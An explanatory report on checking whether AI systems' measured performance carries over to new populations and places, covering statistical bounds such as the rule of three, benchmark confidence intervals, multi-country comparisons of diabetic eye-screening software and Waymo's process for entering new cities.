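A model may do worse on outside data because the model is poor or because the patients are different. To help tell which, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose sorting the outside patients by how closely they resemble those in the development data. They tried this with 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. In each round, they built a model to predict death within 30 days using data from four hospitals, then tested it on patients from the fifth.

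They measured similarity with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record and then tries to reconstruct it. The network is trained on records from the development hospitals, so it reconstructs similar records well and unusual ones badly. The size of its error indicates how unusual a patient is. The network doesn't require data on which patients died, and one hospital can share it with another without sharing its patients' records.

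The researchers scored predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and what happened (1 for a death, 0 for survival). A lower score is better. They chose it partly because a hospital's score is the weighted average of the scores for its groups of patients, like the failure rate F above. This is not true of the AUC, the ranking measure in the sepsis studies.

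At four of the five hospitals, the model did worse than on patients from the development hospitals. The team then reweighted the outside patients to match the development data. The gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four, which suggests that most of it came from differences in the mix of patients. A clear gap remained at the fourth, probably for another reason, such as a different relation between patients' recorded condition and their risk of death.

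Unusual patients also matter to a hospital that wants to use the model, because the model's scores were markedly worse for them at every hospital. Two hospitals had a small group of these patients and could use the model while withholding its predictions for them. At the other three, they were a substantial share of patients, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend adapting the model first.

Part of this difference may come from the Brier score, which tends to be higher where deaths are more common. A model that correctly gives everyone in a group a 3% risk of death has an expected score of 0.029, compared with 0.09 if the correct risk is 10%. Unusual patients may die more often, which would make their scores look worse even if the predictions were just as good. There is also no natural cutoff between similar and unusual patients, and the autoencoder uses only what is in the record, so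 a hospital still needs local validation.

### A test set is also a sample

Every failure rate in the weighted sum is an estimate from a limited number of cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows how this affects benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare language models. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's exact questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included (generalised accuracy).

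Suppose a model always gets the same 160 questions right on a 200-question benchmark. Its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 80%, but another 200 questions of the same sort might be harder. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on questions of this sort is 80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 74% to 86%. Running the same questions again would not narrow this interval, because the model would give the same answers.

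Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the confidence intervals were wider for generalised accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and two models can differ significantly on a benchmark but not in generalised accuracy. A firm that buys the model with the top score may be choosing one that scored higher only because of which questions were asked.

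The researchers also separated variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Some of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much worse on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, their answers to the same question varied more. Adding questions would therefore help an evaluator more on the table problems, while repeating questions would help more on the logic problems. The statistical model used to separate the two kinds of variation also gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy, but it required extra assumptions about the questions.

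Even generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. The wider interval doesn't account for a law firm in another country asking different kinds of questions. The firm needs results for each kind of question its lawyers ask, and data on how often they ask each kind.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Estimates are weakest for rare, serious failures, because a service may not have had any yet. Suppose it has handled n independent cases without a failure, and each case had the same probability q of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

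(1 − q)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so:

q ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a service has no failures in n cases, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. After 300 cases without a failure, that upper limit is 1%. A supplier needs 30,000 cases without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A trial the size of IDx-DR's, with 819 people, would rule out only rates above about 1 in 270 if it had no failures. The true rate may be far below the limit, but the record alone cannot show that. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the supplier would then need about 47,000 cases.

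Zhao's illustrative standard for a customer-support chatbot sets a less extreme target. A company accepts the chatbot only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of severe failures is below 2.5% per billing dispute. By the rule of three, about 120 conversations without a severe failure would be enough, provided they are independent and resemble the disputes of the customers the chatbot will serve. But the conversations would not be independent if they came from only 12 customers, with ten each, and the chatbot either failed a given customer every time or never did. The company would then have only 12 independent cases, and the bound would be about 22%.

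### RAND's mileage calculation

Road deaths are so rare that the rule of three requires very long test distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long these would be for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would need to travel 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

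This is the easiest version of the test because it assumes no deaths. If deaths occur, the supplier has to estimate their rate. With x deaths, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x times the estimate, so getting within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. The table gives the distances for deaths, injuries and crashes.

| What the supplier wants to show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
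|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for humans, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for humans, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance in the last row would give the supplier an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That distance depends heavily on the size of the improvement. If driverless cars caused only 5% fewer deaths than humans, it would take 215 billion miles to show this, while a very large improvement would take far fewer. The human rate used for comparison also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

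Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Their calculation still matters now that driverless cars carry passengers. Waymo's record of more than 270 million driverless miles is long enough for a serious comparison of injuries, but well short of the billions that a comparison of deaths could require. If regulators ignored all experience from elsewhere, Waymo would have to build its safety record from zero in each new city, so it matters how much of the existing record should count.

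### A clean record in a different mix

Reweighting doesn't help much if nothing has gone wrong. Every observed failure rate is zero, and the weighted sum is zero for any mix. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, solve this by assuming the worst. They look for the set of true failure rates that would do the most harm in the new place while still being compatible with the clean record. The 95% bound is approximately:

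3 × the largest value of (w_k / n_k)

Here w_k is the share of situation k in the new place, and n_k is the number of past cases of it. If the mix of situations hasn't changed, the bound is the ordinary rule of three. Otherwise, it is multiplied by the largest ratio of new share to old share.

Suppose another car has driven 3 million miles without a failure, again with 99% on motorways and 1% on city streets. The rule of three gives a bound of one failure per million miles. In a region where city streets make up 10% of the miles, the bound rises to ten per million, because the car has driven only 30,000 miles on city streets, too few to rule out a rate of 100 failures per million miles on them. Its 3 million miles therefore give about the same bound for the new region as 300,000 failure-free miles driven in the new region's mix of roads.

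Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of emergency, but only six of them cover the rarest kind. The upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If the rarest kind grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of emergencies, the bound rises 40-fold, to about 4%. An extra 300 tests of that kind would have kept it to about 0.2%. With 300 extra tests of every kind, the original bound would hold even if any kind's share grew by up to ten percentage points. A supplier that expects to expand can therefore gain much more from testing situations that are rare at home but common elsewhere than from just running more tests.

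These bounds still depend on the failure rate within each kind of situation staying the same, and they can't rule out failure in kinds of situations the service has never met. If 2% of cases in the new place are of an untested kind, the service might fail in all of them, so the bound cannot be below 2%.

The supplier also needs detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record when a car's safety monitor made an error but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. As a made-up example, suppose a log records four errors in 50,000 decisions but not their type, and 1% of the decisions involved real danger. If all four errors were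 missed dangers, the monitor missed 4 of 500 dangers. At that rate, it would make 8 errors per 10,000 decisions in a new place where 10% of decisions involve danger. If all four were false alarms, it would make fewer than one error per 10,000 decisions there.

### Credit for past safe operation

Long before driverless cars, engineers had to decide how much a product's service history should count in an environment it wasn't developed for. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses this problem. For equipment at the two highest safety levels, it quotes a recommendation of one million operating hours and at least two years' experience, along with a safety analysis. By the rule of three, a million hours without a failure gives an upper bound of three failures per million hours. The international standard IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure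 per ten million hours for equipment in continuous use at the lower of those two levels, so service history on this scale can supply only part of the proof.

The rest has to come from knowledge of how the system was built and tested. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues for combining this knowledge with road test results, and warns that software updates and new environments change how often failures occur. Assessors usually combine the two with Bayesian inference, giving each possible failure rate a probability and updating these probabilities as results come in. But hardly anyone can justify a precise probability for every possible rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs from the assessor, and calculates the lowest level of confidence consistent with those beliefs and the results.

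Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use this method to support a more modest claim than RAND's. They calculate the chance of getting through the next period without an accident, rather than a bound on the long-run accident rate. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a vehicle has no design fault that could cause an accident. After a period without accidents, the assessor can be at least 94% confident that the vehicle will have none for a further period five times as long. A vehicle with a serious fault would probably have had an accident already, and one with a very slight fault will probably get through the next period too. The 94% figure allows for the worst case, which is a fault between these two.

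This confidence lasts for less time when a fleet is growing. A fleet that adds the same number of vehicles each month will cover five times its past mileage in about 1.45 times the time it has been running. A clean year then supports confidence for about 17 more months, instead of five years for a fleet of constant size.

The assessor's initial 90% also needs justification. Bishop and colleagues think such confidence is plausible for a vehicle doing a simple job in a mine or factory, where a basic safety system can stop it before it hits anything. They do not claim it for cars in public traffic, where they suggest starting from the weaker belief that the accident rate is very low but not zero. That belief supports predictions over much shorter periods. After a single accident, the confidence would no longer be justified. Most importantly for a move to a new place, the vehicle and the way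 people use it must stay the same or change only for the better.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) covers the case where the new conditions are probably no worse. In its numerical example, a car that has driven in a city in winter now has to drive there in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios.

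The assessor wants to show that the summer failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident of this from the summer record alone. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the figure to 89.9%. About 120 extra summer scenarios would raise it by the same amount, so one summer scenario counts for roughly eight winter ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how far the confidence can rise.

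This is a sensible compromise between counting the old record in full and ignoring it, but the eight-to-one ratio depends on the numbers the assessor chose, so it is not a general rule. The 90% is also a judgement. Having fewer difficult situations in summer supports the 90% only if the car handles each kind of situation as well as it did in winter, which reweighting also requires. The example also moves from harder conditions to easier ones in a single city. A supplier expanding from a dry city to a snowy one would find it much harder to defend the belief that the new conditions are no worse, and without that belief its old record would count for little.

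## Do eye-screening systems work equally well in different countries?

Diabetic eye screening is a good case for checking whether results from one country hold in another, because researchers have tested several suppliers' products on the same photographs in the United States, England and Tanzania. In London and Tanzania, the products detected nearly all of the most serious disease. They differed much more on milder disease and false alarms, and the products that did best in London did not do best in Tanzania.

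### From photograph to referral

The photographs of each eye usually include one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. A neural network then checks the photographs for signs of damage, which, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, include microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits. If the signs are strong enough to pass the supplier's cutoff, the system recommends a referral.

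Doctors grade retinopathy as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. At the proliferative stage, fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye and can cause blindness. Disease is "referable" if it meets the local rule for sending someone to a specialist, and the rules differ. The health service for US veterans refers people with any retinopathy. England refers people with moderate or worse retinopathy, and people with mild retinopathy if they also have damage at the macula (maculopathy).

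An ungradable image is one that is too dark, blurred or obstructed to judge, often because the patient has a cataract or small pupils. Researchers may leave these images out or count them as needing referral, reasoning that a patient who can't be assessed should see a specialist. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, cite a review of 34 real-world studies that found a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%, but only for gradable images. They warn that leaving out ungradable images can make a programme look safer than it is, and that the people left out may already have poor access to care.

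*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that IDx-DR had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity for disease worse than mild in its 2018 American trial. Both results exceeded the FDA's benchmarks, which *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) gives as 85% and 82.5%. However, the trial tested only one product in one country.

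### Seven systems and American veterans

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) compared seven systems from five companies on 311,604 images of 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Clinics had taken the images during routine screening between 2006 and 2018, and no company had used them to build its product. Each system classified each visit as needing a referral or not. The researchers compared these classifications with the original human grades.

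The seven systems' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%, even though each was already in clinical use somewhere or had a regulator's approval. UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* concluded that the algorithms "don't perform as well as they claim".

The study counted mild retinopathy and ungradable images, as well as more serious disease, as reasons to refer. Of the 8,465 visits that should have led to a referral, 46% had ungradable images, 39% showed only mild disease, and 15% showed moderate disease or worse. A system could therefore get a poor score mainly because it graded bad photographs instead of rejecting them, so the low sensitivities don't mean that the systems missed up to half of all serious disease.

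To assess performance by severity, experts regraded the images from 735 visits. Measured against the new grades, the original human graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%, and only one system matched them on both. For moderate disease or worse in gradable images, the human graders missed no cases and three systems did about as well. One system missed 26% of proliferative cases, a serious failure under any referral rule.

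How the photographs are taken also matters. Atlanta and Seattle used the same model of camera, but Atlanta's staff had extensive training, gave every patient drops to widen the pupils and retook poor photographs. Seattle did not routinely use drops. As a result, 16.2% of Seattle's visits had ungradable images, compared with 2.5% of Atlanta's.

The systems' positive predictive values were 42% to 63% in Seattle and 25% to 39% in Atlanta. Lee and colleagues suggest that this was because retinopathy was less common in Atlanta, at 15% against 30%, but those percentages include ungradable images. Retinopathy appeared in 12% of Atlanta's visits and 14% of Seattle's, so most of the difference between 15% and 30% came from Seattle's larger share of ungradable images.

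### Eight systems in north-east London

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test and names the products. The test used every screening visit to the North East London programme in 2021 and 2022, and 201,438 visits by 126,365 people had complete grades. Staff dilated patients' pupils, and up to three human graders assessed each visit. The suppliers had no access to the grades.

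With ungradable images left out, sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The systems flagged 13.5% to 69.5% of the visits that did not need a referral. NEC's system had the highest sensitivity and the most false alarms. English standards require human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and only the system from Remidio, an Indian company, met both.

Rudnicka and colleagues propose using the systems only to clear low-risk people, so the programme would not need every system to meet the specificity standard. Human graders would still check everyone the system flagged. A false alarm would take up some of a grader's time, while a missed case could go unseen until the next screening.

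The missed cases were mostly mild. About three-quarters of London's referable cases were mild retinopathy with maculopathy, and sensitivity for these ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%. Sensitivity was 96.7% to 99.8% for moderate or severe disease and 95.8% to 99.5% for proliferative disease. Among 18,887 referable cases in people with good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 that led to an urgent hospital referral. These results are better than the American ones, but the study also used newer products, dilated pupils and a different referral rule.

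### Ethnicity and age

London's results help to separate the effects of differences between patients from those of differences between places, because people of different ethnic groups attended the same programme and had the same graders. About 39% of the visits were by South Asian people, 32% by White people and 17% by Black people.

Each system's sensitivity usually varied between groups by less than two percentage points for moderate disease or worse, and by less than five points for mild retinopathy with maculopathy. False alarm rates varied more, and which group had the higher rate depended on the system. Among people who did not need a referral, DRISTi flagged 54% of White patients and 38% of Black patients, while EyeArt flagged 36% and 48%.

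A likely reason is that severe disease scores far above the cutoff and mild disease scores close to it. Suppose a system refers anyone who scores over 50, and darker pigment at the back of the eye lowers every score by 5. A patient with extensive bleeding might score 90 instead of 95 and still be referred, but a patient with one or two microaneurysms might score 48 instead of 53 and be missed. The lower scores would also make false alarms less likely for healthy eyes with harmless marks.

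These scores are made up, but DRISTi's results fit the pattern. It caught 91% of referable disease in White patients and 84% in Black patients, and it also had a higher false-positive rate in White patients. EyeArt's sensitivity was about 98% in every group, which left little room for it to vary.

Some of the variation in results for mild disease may also come from errors in the human grades. Rudnicka and colleagues cite evidence that human graders miss 11% of mild retinopathy cases but only 2% to 4% of referable ones, so when a system and a grader disagree about a single tiny spot, the system may be right.

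Age made a bigger difference than ethnicity for several products. MONA, one of the eight systems, caught 90% of referable disease in people under 30 but 76% in people aged 75 or over. When ungradable images were counted as referable, its sensitivity fell from 87% to 59%. Older people more often have cataracts and small pupils, which make photographs harder to read. In a separate check at two London programmes, human graders' first-stage sensitivity for active proliferative disease also fell, from 99% in the youngest group to 92% in the oldest. A supplier that moves to an area with many older patients should expect more errors, whatever their ethnicity.

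### Three of the same products in Tanzania

Charles Cleland and colleagues then tested four systems on 2,068 photographs of 689 people from a screening programme in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026), this was the first head-to-head comparison of commercial systems in an African population. Trained graders from the English programme provided the correct answers, and a senior grader settled disagreements.

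Three of the products had also been in the London study. The table counts ungradable images as referable when it gives sensitivity.

| | MONA | OphtAI | Remidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, London | 75.2% | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| Sensitivity, Tanzania | 89.5% | 83.9% | 93.7% |
| Specificity, London | 86.5% | 74.5% | 80.9% |
| Specificity, Tanzania | 76.8% | 79.0% | 70.3% |

OphtAI had the highest sensitivity and lowest specificity of the three systems in London, and the reverse in Tanzania. A buyer in Kilimanjaro who wanted to miss as few cases as possible and relied on the London results would have chosen the system that missed the largest share of cases in Tanzania.

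The Tanzanian study was too small to identify a single best system, and its researchers weren't trying to. But chance alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. Remidio's system was almost ten percentage points more sensitive than OphtAI's, and with 379 referable cases, the margin of error for OphtAI's sensitivity is about four points either way.

The fourth system, SELENA+, had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 72.9%. It missed one of 93 cases of proliferative disease, and the other three systems missed none. By the rule of three, a system that misses none of 93 cases could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, so these results are consistent with London's.

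### Why the ranking changed

Patients in Tanzania had more severe eye disease, with proliferative disease making up about a quarter of referable cases there and 8% in London. All three products detect severe disease better than mild disease, so this should raise their sensitivity in Tanzania. London's results for each grade of disease make it possible to estimate by how much.

| London, gradable images only | MONA | OphtAI | Remidio |
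|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, no retinopathy | 4.3% | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| Flagged, mild retinopathy only | 44.1% | 66.3% | 54.3% |
| Flagged, mild with maculopathy | 79.9% | 87.3% | 83.5% |
| Flagged, moderate or severe | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Flagged, proliferative | 96.8% | 95.8% | 97.1% |

Reweighting London's results as if a quarter of referable cases had been proliferative, with the other grades in their usual proportions, raises sensitivity from 84% to about 86% for MONA, from 87% to 89% for Remidio and from 90% to 91% for OphtAI. The severity mix can therefore explain part of the rise in Tanzania, and more of it if moderate and severe disease were also more common there. But no mix of these grades would put OphtAI ten points behind Remidio, because OphtAI is well ahead on mild disease with maculopathy and at most about one point behind on anything worse.

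Ungradable images, which human graders could not read, explain more of the gap in Tanzania, where OphtAI's sensitivity was 9.8 points below Remidio's. Without those images, all four systems had sensitivities between 91.2% and 96.6%, so OphtAI could have been at most 5.4 points behind. The ungradable images therefore account for at least 4.4 points of the gap. In London, the published figures imply that MONA flagged only about 36% of the visits that graders called ungradable, while Remidio's system flagged about 51% and OphtAI about 56%.

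The mix of patients cannot account for the false-alarm rates of all three systems in Tanzania. In London, 23% of the people who did not need a referral had mild retinopathy, and the systems flagged them far more often than people with healthy eyes. If that share had been about 47% in Tanzania, London's rates for each group would predict almost exactly the false-alarm rates that MONA and Remidio had there. But they would also predict that OphtAI would flag 38% of people who did not need a referral, and it flagged only 21%. All the systems processed the same photographs, so the share with mild retinopathy was the same for each.

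OphtAI may have used a different cutoff or been a different version. Six of London's eight systems had a second approved cutoff, intended for more severe disease, which lowered both false alarms and sensitivity. Suppliers also update their software, and the version of OphtAI tested in London was 2.3. Results under the same brand name can differ widely. EyeArt 2.0 had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 91.1% in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, which covered more than 100,000 visits. EyeArt 3.0.0 had 98.2% and 60.2% in London, although the patients and the grading were different too.

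Different grading rules are less likely to explain the London–Tanzania reversal, because graders from the English programme assessed both sets of images. But the procedures differed. London's graders could see patients' ages and eyesight results, and a second grader checked only 10% of the visits where the first had found no retinopathy.

Camera differences are harder to rule out as an explanation. London's clinics used a range of approved cameras and typically took six photographs per visit, while the Tanzanian study had an average of three per person. A product may work better with one camera's colours or sharpness than another's. To test this, researchers would have to photograph the same patients with different cameras and run the same version of the product, with the same cutoff, on each set of photographs.

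### How common the disease is

About 12% of visits in London showed referable disease, compared with 55% of the people in the Tanzanian study. The 55% appears to include some people with ungradable images, and the comparable figure for London is 15%. Even so, the difference is large enough to change how likely it is that a referred person has referable disease.

If a system had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 80% in both places, 38% of the people it flagged would have referable disease where 12% of patients have it, and 84% would where 55% have it. MONA's actual results differed in the same direction. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, was 47% in London and works out at about 82% in Tanzania, even though its specificity was ten points lower in Tanzania.

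An all-clear is less reliable where disease is more common. In London, at least 96% of the people each system cleared did not need a referral. In Tanzania, the graders would have referred 61 of the 306 people OphtAI cleared, or one in five, although some of the 61 had ungradable images rather than visible disease. A clinic in Kilimanjaro may want a system that flags more people, while a London programme may care more about limiting the graders' workload.

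Specificity can change too. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested Remidio's system on general outpatients at a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia. Of the 1,198 people with a gradable eye, 11 had referable disease. The system found 10 of them and wrongly flagged four others, so its specificity was 99.7%, and 71% of the people it flagged had the disease. With the specificity it had in Kilimanjaro, that share would have been about 3%.

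The main reason is probably that most of the outpatients didn't have diabetes, so their retinas were easy to classify. The results are much weaker evidence of how well the system would work in a diabetes clinic in Liberia. Of the 80 people who knew they had diabetes, 28 had no gradable eye, so the accuracy figures exclude them. With only 11 cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 59% to 100%.

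### What happened in working clinics

All three head-to-head studies used stored photographs, so they did not capture problems that arise while patients are waiting. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described such problems with the company's system in Thai clinics, where poor lighting spoiled photographs and slow internet connections delayed results. In community screening, quality checks have rejected between 8% and 39% of images, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

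The system later did well in Thailand's national screening programme. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* gives its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease as 91.4% and its specificity as 95.4%. Duggal and colleagues report that in India, a 2019 study led by Google's Varun Gulshan found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 92% at specialist eye hospitals. But these hospitals have experienced photographers and good equipment, and most people in India who need screening will not get it there.

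Duggal and colleagues first tested three systems on 250 people in Punjab under conditions closer to ordinary ones, using a low-cost camera without dilating drops. Specificity ranged from 14% to 96%. One system flagged 89% of eyes, while the human graders found retinopathy in 27%. The team chose the system with the best overall accuracy, which had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. Its supplier then spent four months retraining it and adapting it to the camera and local referral rules.

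The retrained system then ran at a community health centre in Moga district, where an optometrist photographed 343 people. For referable disease, its sensitivity was 78.9% and its specificity was 98.1%. It detected only 26.5% of cases of fluid or deposits at the macula, which can also threaten sight. The paper also gives a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for any retinopathy, but these numbers are probably swapped. The system flagged 124 eyes and the graders found retinopathy in 189, so its sensitivity could not have exceeded 66%.

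The system was also poor at recognising unusable photographs. Human graders called 50 eyes ungradable, 21 of them because of cataracts, but the system accepted nearly all 50 as readable. A patient with a cataract could therefore get an all-clear from a photograph that human graders would have rejected.

Staff and room conditions made a large difference. Problems with lighting and electricity initially made 26% of images ungradable. That fell to 4.4% after the team set up dark rooms, reinforced the equipment and made other changes. Agreement between the system and the graders on retinopathy rose from no better than chance in February to good in June. Nobody retrained the software during those months, so much of the improvement probably came from the optometrist's growing skill with the camera.

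Few patients benefited, though. The centre referred 64 people, and only nine are known to have followed the advice. The number who did may be somewhat higher, because the team reached fewer than half of the 64 by phone. Five of the nine went to facilities that had no eye care. The most common reason people gave for not going was the harvest.

A randomised trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania had a better result. Half got an AI result and counselling on the spot, while the others waited for a health worker at a hospital to read their photographs. Among people with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the other group, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Those in the AI group who attended took an average of 10.9 days to do so, compared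 with 36.9 days in the other group.

The trial combined faster results with face-to-face advice, so it cannot show how much each contributed, and it measured attendance rather than sight. Local conditions had also limited the choice of product. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Selecting an Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Eye Screening in Tanzania*, the team needed a system that worked offline because many rural hospitals had poor internet access and Tanzanian law restricts sending medical images abroad. This ruled out any system that depended on a foreign server, even if it was the most accurate one in London.

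### Most suppliers stayed out

The head-to-head studies cover only a minority of the products on sale. Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies and five took part. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 suppliers and eight took part. For the Tanzania study, researchers identified 26 systems, but only four met the study's criteria and had developers who agreed to take part and allow open publication of the results.

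The suppliers that joined may well have better products than those that declined. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some companies declined because they feared poor results, and that those that accepted may have built their systems on patients similar to London's. In Punjab, an FDA-approved system dropped out after early results showed low specificity. The published ranges are therefore better evidence about these products than about eye-screening AI in general, for which the range is probably wider.

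IDx-DR, the best-known autonomous system in the field, is missing from all three studies. Its supplier was invited to take part in the American and London tests but completed neither. *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms* (Grzybowski and Brona, 2021) compared IDx-DR with one other product on images from a local screening programme, but its sample was not representative of the patients. Buyers therefore have no IDx-DR result that they can compare with those from London or Kilimanjaro.

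Lee and colleagues kept the products anonymous at the companies' request. OphtAI, Retmarker and EyeArt's supplier took part in both the American and London studies, but the American results identify products only by letter, so nobody can check whether these companies' products performed equally well in both countries. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, argue that future studies should name every product and list the companies that declined. Suppliers were named in the London test, yet 32% of those invited joined, compared with 22% for the anonymous American one.

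## How do driverless taxis fare in new cities?

Waymo, unlike most suppliers of eye-screening software, publishes results for one named product in several places. Its taxis have had far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in each of the five metropolitan areas where they have driven enough miles for a comparison. But between December 2025 and November 2026, the company issued five recalls for four kinds of mistake. Few of these mistakes led to a crash, so the crash figures barely reflect them.

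### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo takes the same approach in every new city, according to its *Safe, Routine, Ready*, which announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. It first compares its cars' driving there with a "proven baseline". As a made-up example, suppose the cars brake hard twice per 1,000 miles in established cities and six times in the new one. If most of the extra braking happens at one kind of junction, engineers can focus on those junctions.

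They then adjust the software for local differences where necessary. Waymo reports that these differences "are becoming fewer with every city". This is plausible, since a company that operates in a dozen American cities has met most American road layouts. The adjustments go out in regular software releases, so a change engineers make for Miami can also affect how the cars drive in Phoenix.

Engineers test the changed software in simulation as well as on the road. They can replay a recorded encounter with a faster cyclist, or work out what would have happened if a test driver had not taken the wheel. Simulation is cheap and safe, but it covers only situations that someone has recorded or thought of, and simulated drivers may not behave like local ones.

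Waymo's cars first drive on the road with a trained specialist behind the wheel, then without one while carrying only Waymo employees, and finally with members of the public. In Miami and the other four cities, driverless operation was due to begin months before the first public rides.

This test driving is far too short to establish an injury rate. By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without an injury crash would only rule out rates above 30 per million miles. Human drivers in Phoenix have about two injury crashes per million miles, so it would take about 1.5 million miles without one to show that the cars do better. Before Waymo opens in a city, it therefore has to rely on more frequent events, such as near misses, and on its results from other places.

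### Twelve criteria and who applies them

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo describe the twelve criteria the company uses to decide whether its cars are ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the same analysis to new areas, new vehicles and safety-relevant software updates.

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
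|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from hardware, driving and operations, with the likelihood and worst plausible harm of each |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much damage would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system has passed the test for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
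| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Situations that could cause grave injuries, and how often new ones come to light |
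| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and how quickly staff close them |
| Field safety | Problems with cars in service, and whether to suspend some or all of the service |

The benchmark for collision avoidance is a modeled driver who is sober, alert and already watching the danger, which is a higher standard than the average motorist. To predict collision risk, analysts combine real crashes with simulated ones, including near misses that could have ended worse. Some criteria concern procedure more than driving. Verification and validation, for example, depends partly on whether staff have finished the required checks.

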